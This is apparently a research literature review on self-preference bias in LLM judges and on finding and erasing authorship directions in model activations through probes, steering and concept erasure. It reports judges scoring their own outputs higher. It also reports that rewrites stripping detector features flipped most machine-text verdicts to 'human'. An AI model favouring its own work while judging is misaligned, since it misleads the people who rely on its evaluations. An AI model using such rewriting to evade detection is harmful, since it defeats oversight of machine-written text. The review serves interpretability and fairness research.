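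Length may matter more when judges prefer machine answers to human ones. Ansari and colleagues describe a study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which clinical judges favored AI answers over human ones. This preference seemed to depend more on length and language than on whether the judge could tell who wrote the answer. In one experiment, long answers still scored well when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

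### Removing prose and adding labels

Chae and colleagues' story-ingredient experiment removed prose style and had each of ten models make 30 selections. A simple classifier still identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

The ten models then scored all 300 selections on seven-point scales without being told who had made them. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the researchers found that judges scored their own selections 0.18 points higher on average. The difference fell to 0.003 points when they excluded two judges that gave nearly all their ratings as one of two adjacent scores. The judges varied substantially around this average, so some may still have favored their own selections while others did the opposite.

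Chae and colleagues argue that this result counts against the perplexity account, because a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But they inferred this familiarity from the models' consistent choices and did not measure perplexity. The judges had written none of the sentences, and each selection appeared in random order, so a judge might find its own selection no easier to predict, word by word, than any other selection. The experiment does show that a detectable trace of authorship isn't enough to produce self-preference on average. The judges may have been unable to detect the trace, or they may have detected it without any effect on their scores.

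Judges scored selections higher when they were labelled as the judge's own. The researchers paired each judge's selections with others that it had scored almost equally without labels, then showed it every selection once with each label. Selections labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher on average than the same selections labelled as another language model's (about 4.9 versus 4.5). These averages did not depend on who had actually made the selection, partly because the researchers had matched the pairs on the judge's own scores. The matching does not explain the label's effect, which was measured by comparing scores for the same selection.

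All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another's. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the "other" label.

The researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals, after a separate model had rewritten them all in a similar style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so the label evidently doesn't add a fixed bonus to every judgment.

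### Showing model names

Judges in ordinary evaluations rarely see a label saying "your own". They may see a model's name or no source at all. Ansari and colleagues compared these two conditions using the same answers to 200 medical questions. Judges ranked their own answers 1.24 positions higher than other judges did when names were hidden and 1.15 positions higher when names were visible, a drop of about 8%. Claude Opus 5 was the only individual judge whose change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

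The difference from Chae and colleagues may come from how the labels were worded. "Your own selection" states the relationship directly, while a judge that reads "GPT-5.6 Sol" has to recognize the name as its own. A model's name also has a reputation, which can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to self-preference. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), a judge from Anthropic scored texts 0.28 points higher under rival companies' labels, while a judge from Google scored them 0.18 points lower. The effects also varied by document, and the Anthropic judge's preference for rival labels reached 0.77 points on a text about chess.

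The penalty that Haverals and Martin found for an "AI-generated" label also appeared when 14 models judged one another's texts. On average, the models favored texts labeled as human-written by 25.8 percentage points, whichever model had written them.

In the medical results, judges favored their own answers even when they saw no names. Ansari and colleagues think style, formatting or ways of reasoning are more likely causes than explicit self-identification. They also told the judges not to infer who had written an answer. But the style was still visible, and the judges may have recognized it as their own despite the instruction. The self-preference in the blind condition could therefore depend on an internal representation of authorship.

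### What an authorship direction could capture

An authorship direction is more likely to capture style than any other feature, because a probe trained on texts from different sources will use whatever distinguishes them, which usually includes word choice and formatting. The synonym experiment suggests that small differences of this kind affect both recognition and preference. Erasing the direction could therefore reduce the favoritism that comes from style, provided the verdict doesn't also depend on stylistic features that the direction misses.

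An authorship direction could partly encode how predictable a text is. A language model computes a probability for each next token, so this information should be available inside it. If machine-written text is more predictable to the judge, a "machine-written" direction may partly encode that difference, but an "I wrote this" direction may not, since Ackerman and Panickssery found that perplexity had little relation to self-recognition in Llama3-8b-Instruct.

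Erasing an authorship direction would probably not remove favoritism based on shared content, so the judge would still favor answers it agrees with. The answer a judge agrees with changes from question to question, so a single direction fitted to texts on many subjects is unlikely to encode it. The exception would be a direction derived from the judge's own claims of authorship on factual questions. If judges claim to have written the answers they agree with, such a direction could contain agreement as well as authorship, and erasing it might make the judge worse at recognizing correct answers.

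The erased direction should capture the stated author if researchers find it by contrasting prompts that say "your own" with prompts that say "another language model". If they contrast unlabelled texts instead, it may capture only style, and the judge could still respond to the label after the erasure. Even erasing a direction that captured both would not affect every verdict the same way, since labels raise scores for some judges and criteria and lower them for others.

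Erasure is therefore most likely to change verdicts when judges compare unlabelled texts that differ in style but agree in substance. When two answers disagree about the facts, a judge that keeps voting for its own answer may simply be repeating its original mistake.

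## Finding "machine-written" in a model's activations

Researchers have to find the concept "machine-written" in a judge's activations before they can erase it. Most of the relevant work is on detecting machine-written text by training probes on a language model's activations.

### One probe per layer

The main method of Quaremba and colleagues has four steps:

1. Llama-3-8B reads a text, and the researchers record the last token's activation vector at each of the 32 layers. Each token can draw on all the tokens before it, so the last one can carry information about the whole text.
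2. At each layer, they find the 100 directions along which the training texts vary most (their principal components). They then describe each text by its position along these directions, which reduces 4,096 numbers to 100.
3. They fit a logistic regression at each layer to separate human from machine texts. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give that layer's "machine-written" direction v.
4. To score a new text, they project its activation vector h onto v at each layer and average the results: score = (1/32) × Σ h·v.

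Only the results on new texts matter here, because a linear boundary over 4,096 numbers per text can fit almost any labelling of 1,500 training texts, even a random one.

When the researchers plotted Wikipedia texts along the two strongest components, human and machine texts overlapped at the first layer but formed separate groups from about layer 6. On their hardest benchmark, a probe that used only the first layer did little better than guessing. At that layer, the last token's vector contains little information about the preceding text, so the model evidently builds up the signal as it processes the text.

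The researchers also replaced the logistic regression with small neural networks, which can draw curved boundaries. The more complex the network, the worse it did on test texts, so the researchers concluded that the boundary is mostly linear. But complex networks can do worse because they overfit the training texts, so the result doesn't rule out additional nonlinear information about authorship.

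### Transfer to new kinds of text

Quaremba and colleagues report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They used four benchmarks with four subsets each. To test transfer, they trained a probe on one subset and evaluated it on the others in the same benchmark. They compared the probes with RoBERTa, a smaller language model they fine-tuned as a detector.

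| Benchmark | Subsets differ in | Probe, same subset | Probe, transfer | RoBERTa, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL | Domain | 1.00 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.78–0.91 |
| MultiSocial | Language | 0.92–0.96 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.64–0.85 |
| RAID | Model that wrote the text | 0.97–0.99 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.91–0.97 |
| TSM | Wikipedia writing task | 0.90–0.98 | 0.81–0.95 | 0.74–0.85 |

The probes came close to their best results with only 10 to 100 training texts. The directions from different subsets were also similar, with small angles between them at layer 16 within a benchmark and moderate angles across benchmarks. The probes therefore seem to detect something common to machine text in many settings, along with something specific to each dataset.

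Quaremba and colleagues also scored human texts that an AI had polished to different degrees, and measured how much each differed from the original. The more the AI had changed a text, the higher it tended to score, although the probes were trained only on texts labelled "human" or "machine". The researchers conclude that the direction encodes a continuous scale of "machineness".

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, give a reason to doubt that this scale measures a single property. They compared 14 stylistic properties in about 45,000 human and machine texts and 273,420 AI-edited ones. Machine-written texts had a more diverse vocabulary than human texts and higher word-frequency entropy, meaning they used their words more evenly. Editing raised diversity only slightly and lowered entropy. Its largest effect was on lexical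 density (the share of content words), which does little to separate human from machine text. A probe's score combines many properties, so editing can raise it even though AI-edited and machine-written texts differ from human texts in different ways.

### The narrower region of machine text

Quaremba and colleagues also used four measures to compare how human and machine texts spread out in activation space. Entropy and effective rank are high when the variation among texts is distributed over many directions. Anisotropy is the share of the variation that lies along the strongest direction. If the variation is split equally among ten directions, the effective rank is 10 and the anisotropy is 0.1. If nearly all of it lies along one direction, both are close to 1. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many coordinates are needed to describe where a text lies relative to its neighbors.

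Quaremba and colleagues found that machine texts had lower entropy, effective rank and intrinsic dimension than human texts, and higher anisotropy in most middle and later layers. This means that the model represents machine texts as more alike. The result is compatible with the higher entropy that Shan and colleagues found, because they measured the variety of words within a text, while Quaremba and colleagues measured the variety among texts. A model can use a wide vocabulary in every text and still write all its texts in much the same way. The difference may also arise partly because human texts in such datasets usually come from many people and machine texts from a few models.

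Quaremba and colleagues suggest that the narrower region plausibly explains why a linear probe works, but it can't fully explain it. If two groups have the same center and differ only in width, the narrow group lies inside the wide one, and no flat boundary separates them well. So the groups' average activations must differ too. An edit that removes only the difference in averages could leave the difference in width for later layers to use.

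### A learned vector that widens the gap

Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, change the activations before measuring them. They add the same vector to every token's activations at layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B and let the later layers process the result. They then average the activations from the last quarter of the tokens over the last eight layers, and scale the average to length 1. The detector's score is

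score = (μ_machine − μ_human) · f(x)

where f(x) is the scaled average for text x, and the two μ are the mean directions for machine and human texts. Training adjusts the added vector so that each text ends up closer to its own group's mean direction. The language model itself doesn't change.

Without the added vector, a detector trained on GPT-3.5's texts gave overlapping scores to human and machine texts. The overlap was 14% for texts by Claude Instant and 18% for texts by Google's PaLM. The vector made the separation much clearer, but its advantage over ordinary probes was small, so most of the information was available without it. In a test on documents in which AI models absent from the training data had revised about half the sentences, the AUC was 0.90 with the vector and 0.88 with the best ordinary probe. When the AI had revised every sentence, the AUCs were 0.97 and 0.96.

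The added vector shifts human and machine texts equally at layer 11, but the later layers make the shifts unequal. On average, the vector lowered the scores of human texts by 1.67 and raised those of machine texts by 0.39. The vector is not itself a "machine-written" direction, so erasing it from a judge would be a poor test of whether the judge relies on authorship. The difference between the two mean directions is a better candidate. The same unequal effect could arise when researchers steer a judge.

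The method worked poorly with some language models. The average AUC was 0.69 with Mistral-7B, 0.77 with Gemma-2-9B and 0.82 with GPT-Neo-2.7B. Liang and Li suggest that human and machine texts remain entangled in the activations of such models. However, GPT-Neo's activations do contain enough information to separate the two. *SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) reached an AUC of at least 0.998 with the same model on the same benchmark by computing a direction at every layer and combining the layers' scores with a small classifier. A probe's failure after an erasure is therefore weak evidence that the concept is gone, since another probe may still find it.

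Much of this evidence comes from texts by older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in DetectRL. Liang and Li also tested texts that newer models had written or revised. The signal is still present in these texts, but it differs between models. Their detector reached an AUC of 0.99 on GPT-5.4's texts when trained on that model's texts, but only 0.90 when trained on texts by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Rewording can also weaken the signal. When Liang and Li tested their detector on polished versions of the texts, its AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.82. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, it caught only 24% of machine texts, down from 97%.

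### The style features behind the signal

A sparse autoencoder can show what a probe's direction consists of. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can recognize, such as a word, a format or a tone.

Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this method to Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. They added up each feature's activity over a text and trained a classifier on the totals. To interpret the most useful features, they read texts in which those features were very active. They also strengthened each feature while the model was writing and had GPT-4o describe how the text changed.

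Five features at layer 16 were useful across many kinds of text. The researchers link them to excessive complexity, assertive claims, wordy introductions, repetition and formality. Others, such as overcomplicated syntax in arXiv papers and excessive detail in finance texts, helped only in particular fields. Two of the most general features did worse than chance on texts by older models such as Flan and T0, so typical machine style has changed over time.

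These interpretations are uncertain. An online catalogue of features links the "complexity" feature to mathematical expressions and the "assertive claims" feature to keywords about diabetes. The dataset also had formatting quirks, such as stray spaces before commas in many human texts and double line breaks in nearly all of GPT-4o's texts. The features most sensitive to these quirks were mostly not the ones that mattered for detection, but one feature that helped identify text by GPT-3.5 and later models was very sensitive to sentence length.

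In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) found much narrower cues. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2b to detect machine-written peer reviews and then broke its activations into features. One of the strongest features responds to the word "thorough" and was active in 79,708 machine reviews and 9,606 human ones. Another responds to double colons after bold headings, which occurred in 54,293 machine reviews and only 11 human ones. Signs of a human reviewer included sentences that start with "I" and opinions hedged with "seems".

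To test whether the detectors depended on these features, Dugan and colleagues gave another model a list of the features active in each machine text and asked it to rewrite the text without them. After three rounds, the rewrites had flipped between 60% and 100% of the verdicts to "human" while changing less than 40% of the text. A general request to make the text sound more human flipped at most 8.7% of the verdicts. This is causal evidence, but it concerns detectors that the researchers had trained to use such features, and an LLM judge has had no such training.

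Gemma-2-2b without the fine-tuning is a closer comparison for a judge. On a large mixed collection of texts, its best features for separating human from machine text included HTML attributes and software license boilerplate. A detector built on the unmodified model's features reached an AUC of 0.94 on a separate test set, compared with 0.86 for the fine-tuned model. A probe can therefore score well on new data without detecting authorship if that data contains the same shortcuts.

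Vishnyakov and Gaintseva found that their directions matched recognizable cues of vocabulary and style but also carried information beyond the surface features they measured. This extra information could be a more abstract representation of authorship, or style features they did not measure.

If the "machine-written" direction is mostly a combination of style features, erasing it could reduce favoritism even in a judge whose decisions don't depend on authorship. Researchers would need to compare the effect with that of erasing a single style feature, such as formality.

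### From detection to judgment

Quaremba and colleagues say they have not established a universal "machine-written" direction, and they leave causality to future work. They also acknowledge many possible confounds in the activations. Length, tone and topic are obvious candidates. On arXiv abstracts, their probe reached an AUC of 0.85 from the first 25 characters. Those four or five words are too few to show much repetition or overcomplicated argument, so at that length the probe probably relies on typical openings or formatting.

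Quality is a more serious confound for a study of judges. Detection benchmarks sort texts by source and don't require the human and machine texts to be equally good. If the machine texts in a dataset contain fewer grammatical errors, a probe can learn to detect correct grammar, and erasing the probe's direction would make a judge worse at noticing errors. Training the probe on pairs of human and machine texts matched for quality, length and topic would reduce this risk.

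These experiments also differ from judging because the model reads a single text without instructions, while a judge reads criteria and often two texts before giving its verdict at the end of the prompt. A direction taken from the last token of an isolated text may not represent authorship at the point where the judge forms its verdict. Self-preference may also depend on a separate "I wrote this" direction.

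Finally, a judge might not use the information that a probe detects. Researchers can check this at the last layer of a reward model with a linear readout. Moving the final hidden state a distance a along a direction v changes the score by a × (w·v), where w is the vector of readout weights. If v is perpendicular to w, the score stays the same, however well a probe can detect authorship along v. There is no such simple calculation for earlier layers, because the effect of a change there depends on how the later layers process it.

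## The direction for "I wrote this" and what removing it does

The closest experiment to erasing an authorship concept from a judge is Ackerman and Panickssery's work on Llama3-8b-Instruct, released in October 2024 and revised in 2025. They found a direction in the residual stream that tracks whether the model claims to have written a text, steered the model with it, and then removed it. They asked the model who had written each text but never which text was better, so how far the direction affects a judge's preferences remains open.

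### Checks on the model's ability

A direction for "I wrote this" only makes sense in a model that can recognize its own writing. Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether Llama can, using four collections of human text for which Llama wrote its own versions. CNN and XSUM contain news summaries, DOLLY contains answers based on Wikipedia articles, and SAD contains continuations of documents such as Reddit posts. They showed Llama one text at a time and asked whether it was the writer. They counted a success when Llama gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own version than for the human one. It succeeded 57% of the time on CNN, 61% on XSUM and 66% on SAD, where guessing would give 50%. The 52% on DOLLY could be chance. The ability is weak in this format, so there is little of it for an erasure to remove.

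When the model compared two texts side by side, it used length as a cue, since its texts were usually longer than human ones. On DOLLY, trimming all texts to the same length made it better at telling its own text from human text, presumably because the human answers there were longer and length had pointed to the wrong text.

On SAD, Llama's own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs, so predictability would have been an almost perfect cue. Yet Llama's choices there had practically no correlation with perplexity (−0.04).

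The base model, Llama3-8b before post-training as a chat assistant, scored between 48.5% and 50.3% on single texts. On some pairs, it also wrongly took the longer text to be someone else's. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model learned what its own writing is like during post-training. The base model may also just be bad at answering questions about itself. Its activations did differ between the two kinds of text, so it had some relevant information that it didn't use.

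### Building the vector

Ackerman and Panickssery built the vector in four steps:

1. They collected 734 pairs of a Llama text and a human text that the model had attributed correctly and with high confidence.
2. They asked about each text again, with two answer options such as "Me" and "Someone else", and varied the wording and order of the options. The model was right about 68% of the time. They kept the 290 pairs where it was right about both texts.
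3. At every layer, and for each of the last ten tokens, they averaged the activations for Llama's texts and for the human texts. The difference between the two averages gave a vector v.
4. They removed the part of v that reflected the wording of the answer. To find that part, they had the model output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", and "I" or "He" in response to simple prompts, and took the differences in activations as a nuisance vector.

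With the nuisance vector n scaled to length 1, the last step is

v ← v − (v·n)n

The most useful version of the direction came from the last token before the model's answer, which the researchers call the output token. They decoded this direction with the Tuned Lens, a tool that shows which words an activation vector makes more likely. One end of the direction decoded to "my", "I" and "match", and the other to "their", "different" and "other".

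The 290 pairs include only correct answers, in which the model claimed the texts it had written and disclaimed the others. True authorship and the model's opinion about authorship therefore always matched, so the vector may represent either one. Including pairs that the model got wrong could have separated the two.

Step 4 also left some of the answer format in the vector. In one trial, the model had to pick the Roman numeral for one, with V as option A and I as option B. It answered correctly until the researchers added the vector, which made it choose A.

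### Steering the claim

Steering worked best at layers 14 to 16 with the vector scaled to three to six times unit length. With these settings, it controlled practically every claim or denial of authorship. Steering at earlier layers did little or produced degenerate output, and the effect weakened quickly after layer 16.

Ackerman and Panickssery checked that the vector wasn't just making the model say yes. On an unrelated task about recognizing people's names, adding it at layer 16 had no effect, but subtracting it had a modest effect at high strength. They attribute this effect to an overlap between "not me" and negation in general.

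The direction seems to cover more than authorship. When steered, the model claimed to be Optimus Prime, the humanoid robot made by Tesla. When asked an open-ended question about who had written a news report on election lawsuits, the unsteered model suggested a journalist, while the steered model said it had written the report.

In another experiment, which the researchers call coloring, they added the vector only to the tokens of the text under evaluation, not to the output token. This also made the model claim or disclaim the text. When the model saw two texts and had to say which was its own, coloring one of them could reverse its choice. The answer in this format is "1" or "2", so the vector can't work by promoting words like "me". A judge choosing between two answers sees a similar prompt but has to answer a different question.

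### Removing the direction

To remove the direction, Ackerman and Panickssery subtracted each activation vector's component along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Removing the direction at layer 16 on the output token reduced the chat model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30% on three datasets, so the model evidently uses this direction when it answers. The removal did not affect the unrelated tasks or the base model. Removing the direction after layer 16 had no effect, which suggests that the decision had already reached the later layers in another form.

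The drop from 50% to 30% doesn't measure how much of the model's recognition depends on the direction. It counts claims regardless of who wrote the text, and setting the component to zero can itself raise or lower the claim rate. Suppose the component averages 3 for the model's own texts and 1 for human texts, and the model claims a text when the value is above 2. Setting every value to 0 would make the model deny every text, while setting every value to 2.5 would make it claim every text, even though both edits remove the same information. A better measure would be the gap between how often the model claims its own texts and how often it claims human ones, before and after the removal.

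Removing the direction from the text's own tokens did much less. Ackerman and Panickssery counted how often the removal made the model less sure of the right answer, using SAD and a new set of Quora questions and answers. If the removal had no systematic effect, this would happen in about half of the trials.

| Task | SAD | Quora |
|---|---|---|
| One text: did you write it? | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| Two texts: which one did you write? | 52.9% | 55.9% |

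The 52.9% result could be due to chance. The other results are statistically significant, but they measure only the direction of each change, so even the 58.1% could come from very small changes in confidence.

### Why removal does less than steering

Adding the vector to the text tokens could reverse the model's answer, but removing it from the same tokens barely mattered. How the signal develops across layers helps explain this. While the model reads a text, the direction is most active at layers 4 to 6, in both the chat and base models, even if nobody has asked about authorship. At the output token, its activity peaks around layer 16 and becomes strongly correlated with the answer between layers 14 and 16, though the correlation appears only in the chat model. Ackerman and Panickssery interpret this as the model first registering features of the text and later turning them into a decision.

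At the output token, the direction summarizes the evidence the model has gathered, so changing it there can override that evidence. On the text tokens, the direction is only one cue among many. The more strongly one of the model's own SAD texts activated the layer-16 vector, the more likely the model was to claim it, but the correlation was only 0.11. For human texts, the correlation with denial was about 0.13. Each correlation accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the model's confidence. Pushing the activations strongly along the direction can still outweigh the other cues, but removing the direction leaves those cues in place. The researchers had not expected a vector built from a few hundred short texts to capture every sign of the model's style.

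Such signs are also easy to find elsewhere in the activations. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had models summarize BBC articles in one or two sentences, then trained a linear classifier on activations averaged over all tokens to tell these summaries from human-written ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.99 without access to the article, while perplexity did no better than guessing (0.48). It worked about equally well at every layer after the first, so removing one direction at layer 16 would leave plenty of authorship information at other layers. The classifier may have detected machine writing in general rather than the model's own, since it only had to tell the summaries from human text.

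Models often fail to use this information when asked about authorship. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), a Qwen model was right only 46% of the time when asked to tell its own texts from human ones, while a calculation on its last-layer activations was right 99.5% of the time. So a model's denial that it wrote a text is poor evidence that the information is missing, even after an erasure.

### Tone and quality

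The texts that activated the vector most strongly were cheerful and conversational. One praised people who donate socks, and another described an aunt and her companion shopping at Chanel. The texts that activated it least included an irritated forum post by someone exhausted from arguing and a technical abstract about computing infrastructure. Ackerman and Panickssery note that the two groups resemble text that post-training encourages and discourages, respectively. The "I wrote this" direction therefore probably also captures tone. If removing it reduced a judge's preference for its own answers, the reason might be that the judge had stopped rewarding cheerfulness.

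The researchers suspect that the vector also partly represents "good". When they steered very strongly with it and asked the model for the best AI assistant, the reply broke down into repeated statements that the model was good.

Behavioral evidence supports this. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan et al., 2026) tested 21 models and found that they tend to claim whichever text they judge to be better. Models were good at recognizing their own text against text from weaker models, but often scored below chance against stronger ones. In pairwise tests, how often a model recognized its own text correlated strongly with how often it rated that text higher (R² between 0.61 and 0.89, depending on the type of text). Quality did not explain all of the results, because most models still did better than chance against models of equal strength.

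In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found an extreme version of this habit. They asked ten large models to pick a text's author from a list of all ten. The models were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. For longer texts, the models named a GPT or Claude model in 97.7% of cases, and their written reasoning often linked good writing to those families.

If Llama3-8b-Instruct also tends to label texts as its own when it would rate them highly, the 290 pairs would tend to match a higher-rated text with a lower-rated one. The vector would then partly encode perceived quality, the same confound that affects "machine-written" probes. The vector also comes only from comparisons with human text, so it may do little to separate Llama's writing from GPT-4's, which a test of self-preference among models requires.

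### Larger models

The closest later erasure test is in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied 25 open-weight models with at least 7 billion parameters. The researchers presented the same neutral description as a message from the assistant (the model's own role), the user or the system, then asked the model who had written it. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the description was in the assistant's message, and at most 0.07 otherwise. Seven of the 25 models recognized "their own" messages in this sense.

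Li and colleagues edited six models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. At each layer they found the eight directions along which the assistant version of a text differed most from the user version. They then gave the assistant version the user version's values along those directions. With x as the activation being edited, y as the matching activation from the user version and the columns of B as the eight directions, the edit is

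x ← x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

This avoids the problem with zero, because the new values come from a real text in the other role. The probability of answering "you" fell to at most 0.07 in all seven cases. Editing eight random directions changed that probability by at most 0.15. The models still answered at least 93% of questions correctly when asked to multiply two numbers or repeat the last number in the message, so the edit hadn't damaged them generally.

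Another experiment tested a decision that depends on authorship without mentioning it. In a number-guessing game, the writer of one message said they had chosen the secret number. The model had to work out from the message's role whether to guess or to wait for a guess. Some models couldn't play reliably even without edits. For those that could, removing the authorship signal from the model's own message or adding it to a user's message shifted the model's behavior as predicted. The signal can therefore affect what a model does even when it isn't asked who wrote a message.

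The mark in this experiment, however, comes from the conversation's formatting, not from style. It is closer to the "your own selection" label that Chae and colleagues gave their judges. When a judge reads two unlabelled answers in a user's message, both carry the same mark, so the mark can't explain why the judge prefers one.

The evidence from larger models is less clear for recognition based on the text itself. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct along a direction related to entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. Without steering, the model claimed its own summaries with a probability of 0.85 and human ones with a probability of 0.16. Steering toward low entropy raised both to about 0.99, and steering toward high entropy lowered both to about 0.05, so the model no longer distinguished the two at either extreme.

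Most of this effect came from tokens outside the summary. Steering only the tokens before it raised the model's claims to have written human summaries from 0.16 to 0.71. Steering only the summary's tokens, in either direction, made the model deny writing every summary. Ackerman and Panickssery's coloring experiment had produced claims in both directions, but with a different vector in a much smaller model. No single direction that G. measured correlated above about 0.6 with the model's claims, which suggests that recognition has several causes. Low entropy can't be the whole explanation, because famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence are very predictable to the model, and it still denies having written them.

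*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found evidence of two separate kinds of recognition. In the implicit kind, models predict the next token with less uncertainty when reading their own text than when reading another model's. The difference was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion, though the base version of Llama-3.1-70B didn't show it.

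The other kind of recognition is explicit. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could often report that someone else had written the opening words of its answer. The researchers reversed these reports by replacing the information the model had stored about the user's question. They then split the replacement into two parts. The part along the directions for entropy and surprise had no effect on the reports, and the rest had the full effect. The explicit reports therefore don't depend on the entropy and surprise signals that accompany implicit recognition.

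G. and Lindsey suggest that this may explain why predictability was related to judges' preferences in Wataoka and colleagues' study but not to claims of authorship in Ackerman and Panickssery's. If preferences depend on the implicit kind of recognition and claims on the explicit kind, erasing the "I wrote this" direction could stop a judge from claiming its own text without reducing its preference for that text. But St. Amand and colleagues found that training models on explicit recognition could raise their preference for their own text, so the two are probably not fully independent.

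The experiment on opening words also differs from judging because the model could compare those words with what it had been about to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes this comparison with earlier intentions as a possible basis for self-recognition. A judge reading an answer from a separate session has no record of those intentions, so it must rely on the text or a label.

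## How concept erasure works and what it guarantees

Removing one direction made Llama3-8b-Instruct claim fewer texts as its own, but it probably left a lot of other authorship information in the activations. Concept erasure methods aim to guarantee that no classifier of a given kind can use the edited activations to tell machine-written from human-written texts. The exact guarantees below cover only linear classifiers. *MUtE* (2026) lists general nonlinear erasure as an open challenge.

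Much of the work on concept erasure began as an attempt to remove gender from representations of words and biographies, so the experiments mostly concern gender or grammar, but the same mathematics applies to authorship.

### Projecting out the difference of means

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed the simplest of the methods, mean projection. Applied to authorship, it has three steps:

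1. Average the activation vectors of the machine texts (μ_M) and of the human texts (μ_H).
2. Take the difference, δ = μ_M − μ_H.
3. Remove every vector's component along δ:

x′ = x − [(x·δ)/(δ·δ)] δ

The two averages differed only along δ, so they are now equal. The edit removes one dimension out of thousands, and computing it takes little more than calculating two averages.

Ackerman and Panickssery used almost the same formula, but they first removed from their vector a direction n that reflected the wording of the answer. Erasing the resulting vector leaves a difference of (δ·n)n between the averages, which a linear probe could use to tell the texts apart, even at the layer and token they edited. Removing n suited their purpose, because they wanted to erase authorship without affecting the model's ability to say yes or no.

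One could instead remove the direction of a trained probe's weight vector, but the research group EleutherAI gives a reason to prefer δ, at least for steering. The researchers' labels may not match the concept the model uses. The model might track "polished" while the labels mark "machine-written". If the model computes its concept as a linear function of its activations, and this function also predicts the labels better than a constant guess, then adding δ always shifts the function's value in the expected direction, and no other direction has a better worst case.

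### Equal means and linear guardedness

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that activations are linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

The first half shows that equal means are enough. A linear predictor computes w·x + b, so its average output for a group equals its output at the group's mean. The usual training losses are convex, so the loss at the average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the individual predictions. The predictor therefore does no better on the real texts than it would if every text sat at its group's mean. If the means coincide, it would then give every text the same output, so it can't do better than a constant guess.

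The second half shows that if the means differ, some linear predictor beats the best constant guess. If π is the share of machine texts, that guess gives every text a probability π of being machine-written. There, the gradient of the logistic regression loss with respect to the weights is −π(1 − π)δ, so unless δ is zero, moving the weights slightly in the direction of δ lowers the loss. A projection that erases a two-class concept by removing a single direction must therefore remove δ, as *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) points out.

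The theorem limits how low a linear classifier's loss can be, but the classifier can still be accurate. Suppose that along some direction, 90% of machine texts have the value 1 and the rest have −9, while 90% of human texts have −1 and the rest have 9. Both groups average 0, so this direction is linearly guarded. But a classifier that labels every positive value "machine" is right 90% of the time. Its loss is still no lower than that of a constant prediction, because its errors on the outliers are too large.

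This explains why Belrose and colleagues can prove that mean projection always achieves linear guardedness, while Haghighatkhah and colleagues, who count misclassified points, warn that outliers can make it fail. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose replacing the mean with a multidimensional median to limit the damage from outliers, but computing that median is impractical in high dimensions. An experimenter who uses mean projection should check a new probe's accuracy as well as its loss.

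### Iterative nullspace projection

Two years before mean projection, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which finds the directions to remove by training classifiers:

1. Train a linear classifier to detect the concept, and call its weight vector w₁.
2. Remove every vector's component along w₁, so that this classifier gives all texts the same output.
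3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until no classifier beats a constant guess.

With each wᵢ scaled to length 1, the edit after m rounds is

x′ = Pₘ … P₂P₁x, where Pᵢ = I − wᵢwᵢᵀ

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors, which represent single words as points in space. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly separate the 7,500 most male-associated words from the 7,500 most female-associated words. After 35 rounds of INLP, linear accuracy fell to 49.3%, though a small neural network still reached 85%. Ten rounds lowered linear accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7%. Someone who tried to erase authorship by removing recognizable style features one at a time, such as formality and wordiness, would probably miss many cues too.

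INLP needs many rounds because a classifier's weight vector usually points in a different direction from δ. Removing the classifier's direction leaves part of the difference between the means, which the next classifier can find. Haghighatkhah and colleagues add that the original experiments used support vector machines, which place their boundary according to the points nearest the other group and largely ignore the rest. When they repeated the gender experiments, mean projection needed one projection and INLP needed 10 to 15.

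Each extra projection can remove useful information and can also produce effects that could be mistaken for effects of erasing the concept. After INLP, the word vectors' correlation with human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Mean projection left the correlation at 0.373, but adding random projections to it produced the same improvement as INLP. The gain came from removing many dimensions, whether or not they encoded gender. An experimenter who erased authorship with INLP and saw verdicts flip could likewise wrongly attribute the flips to the loss of authorship information.

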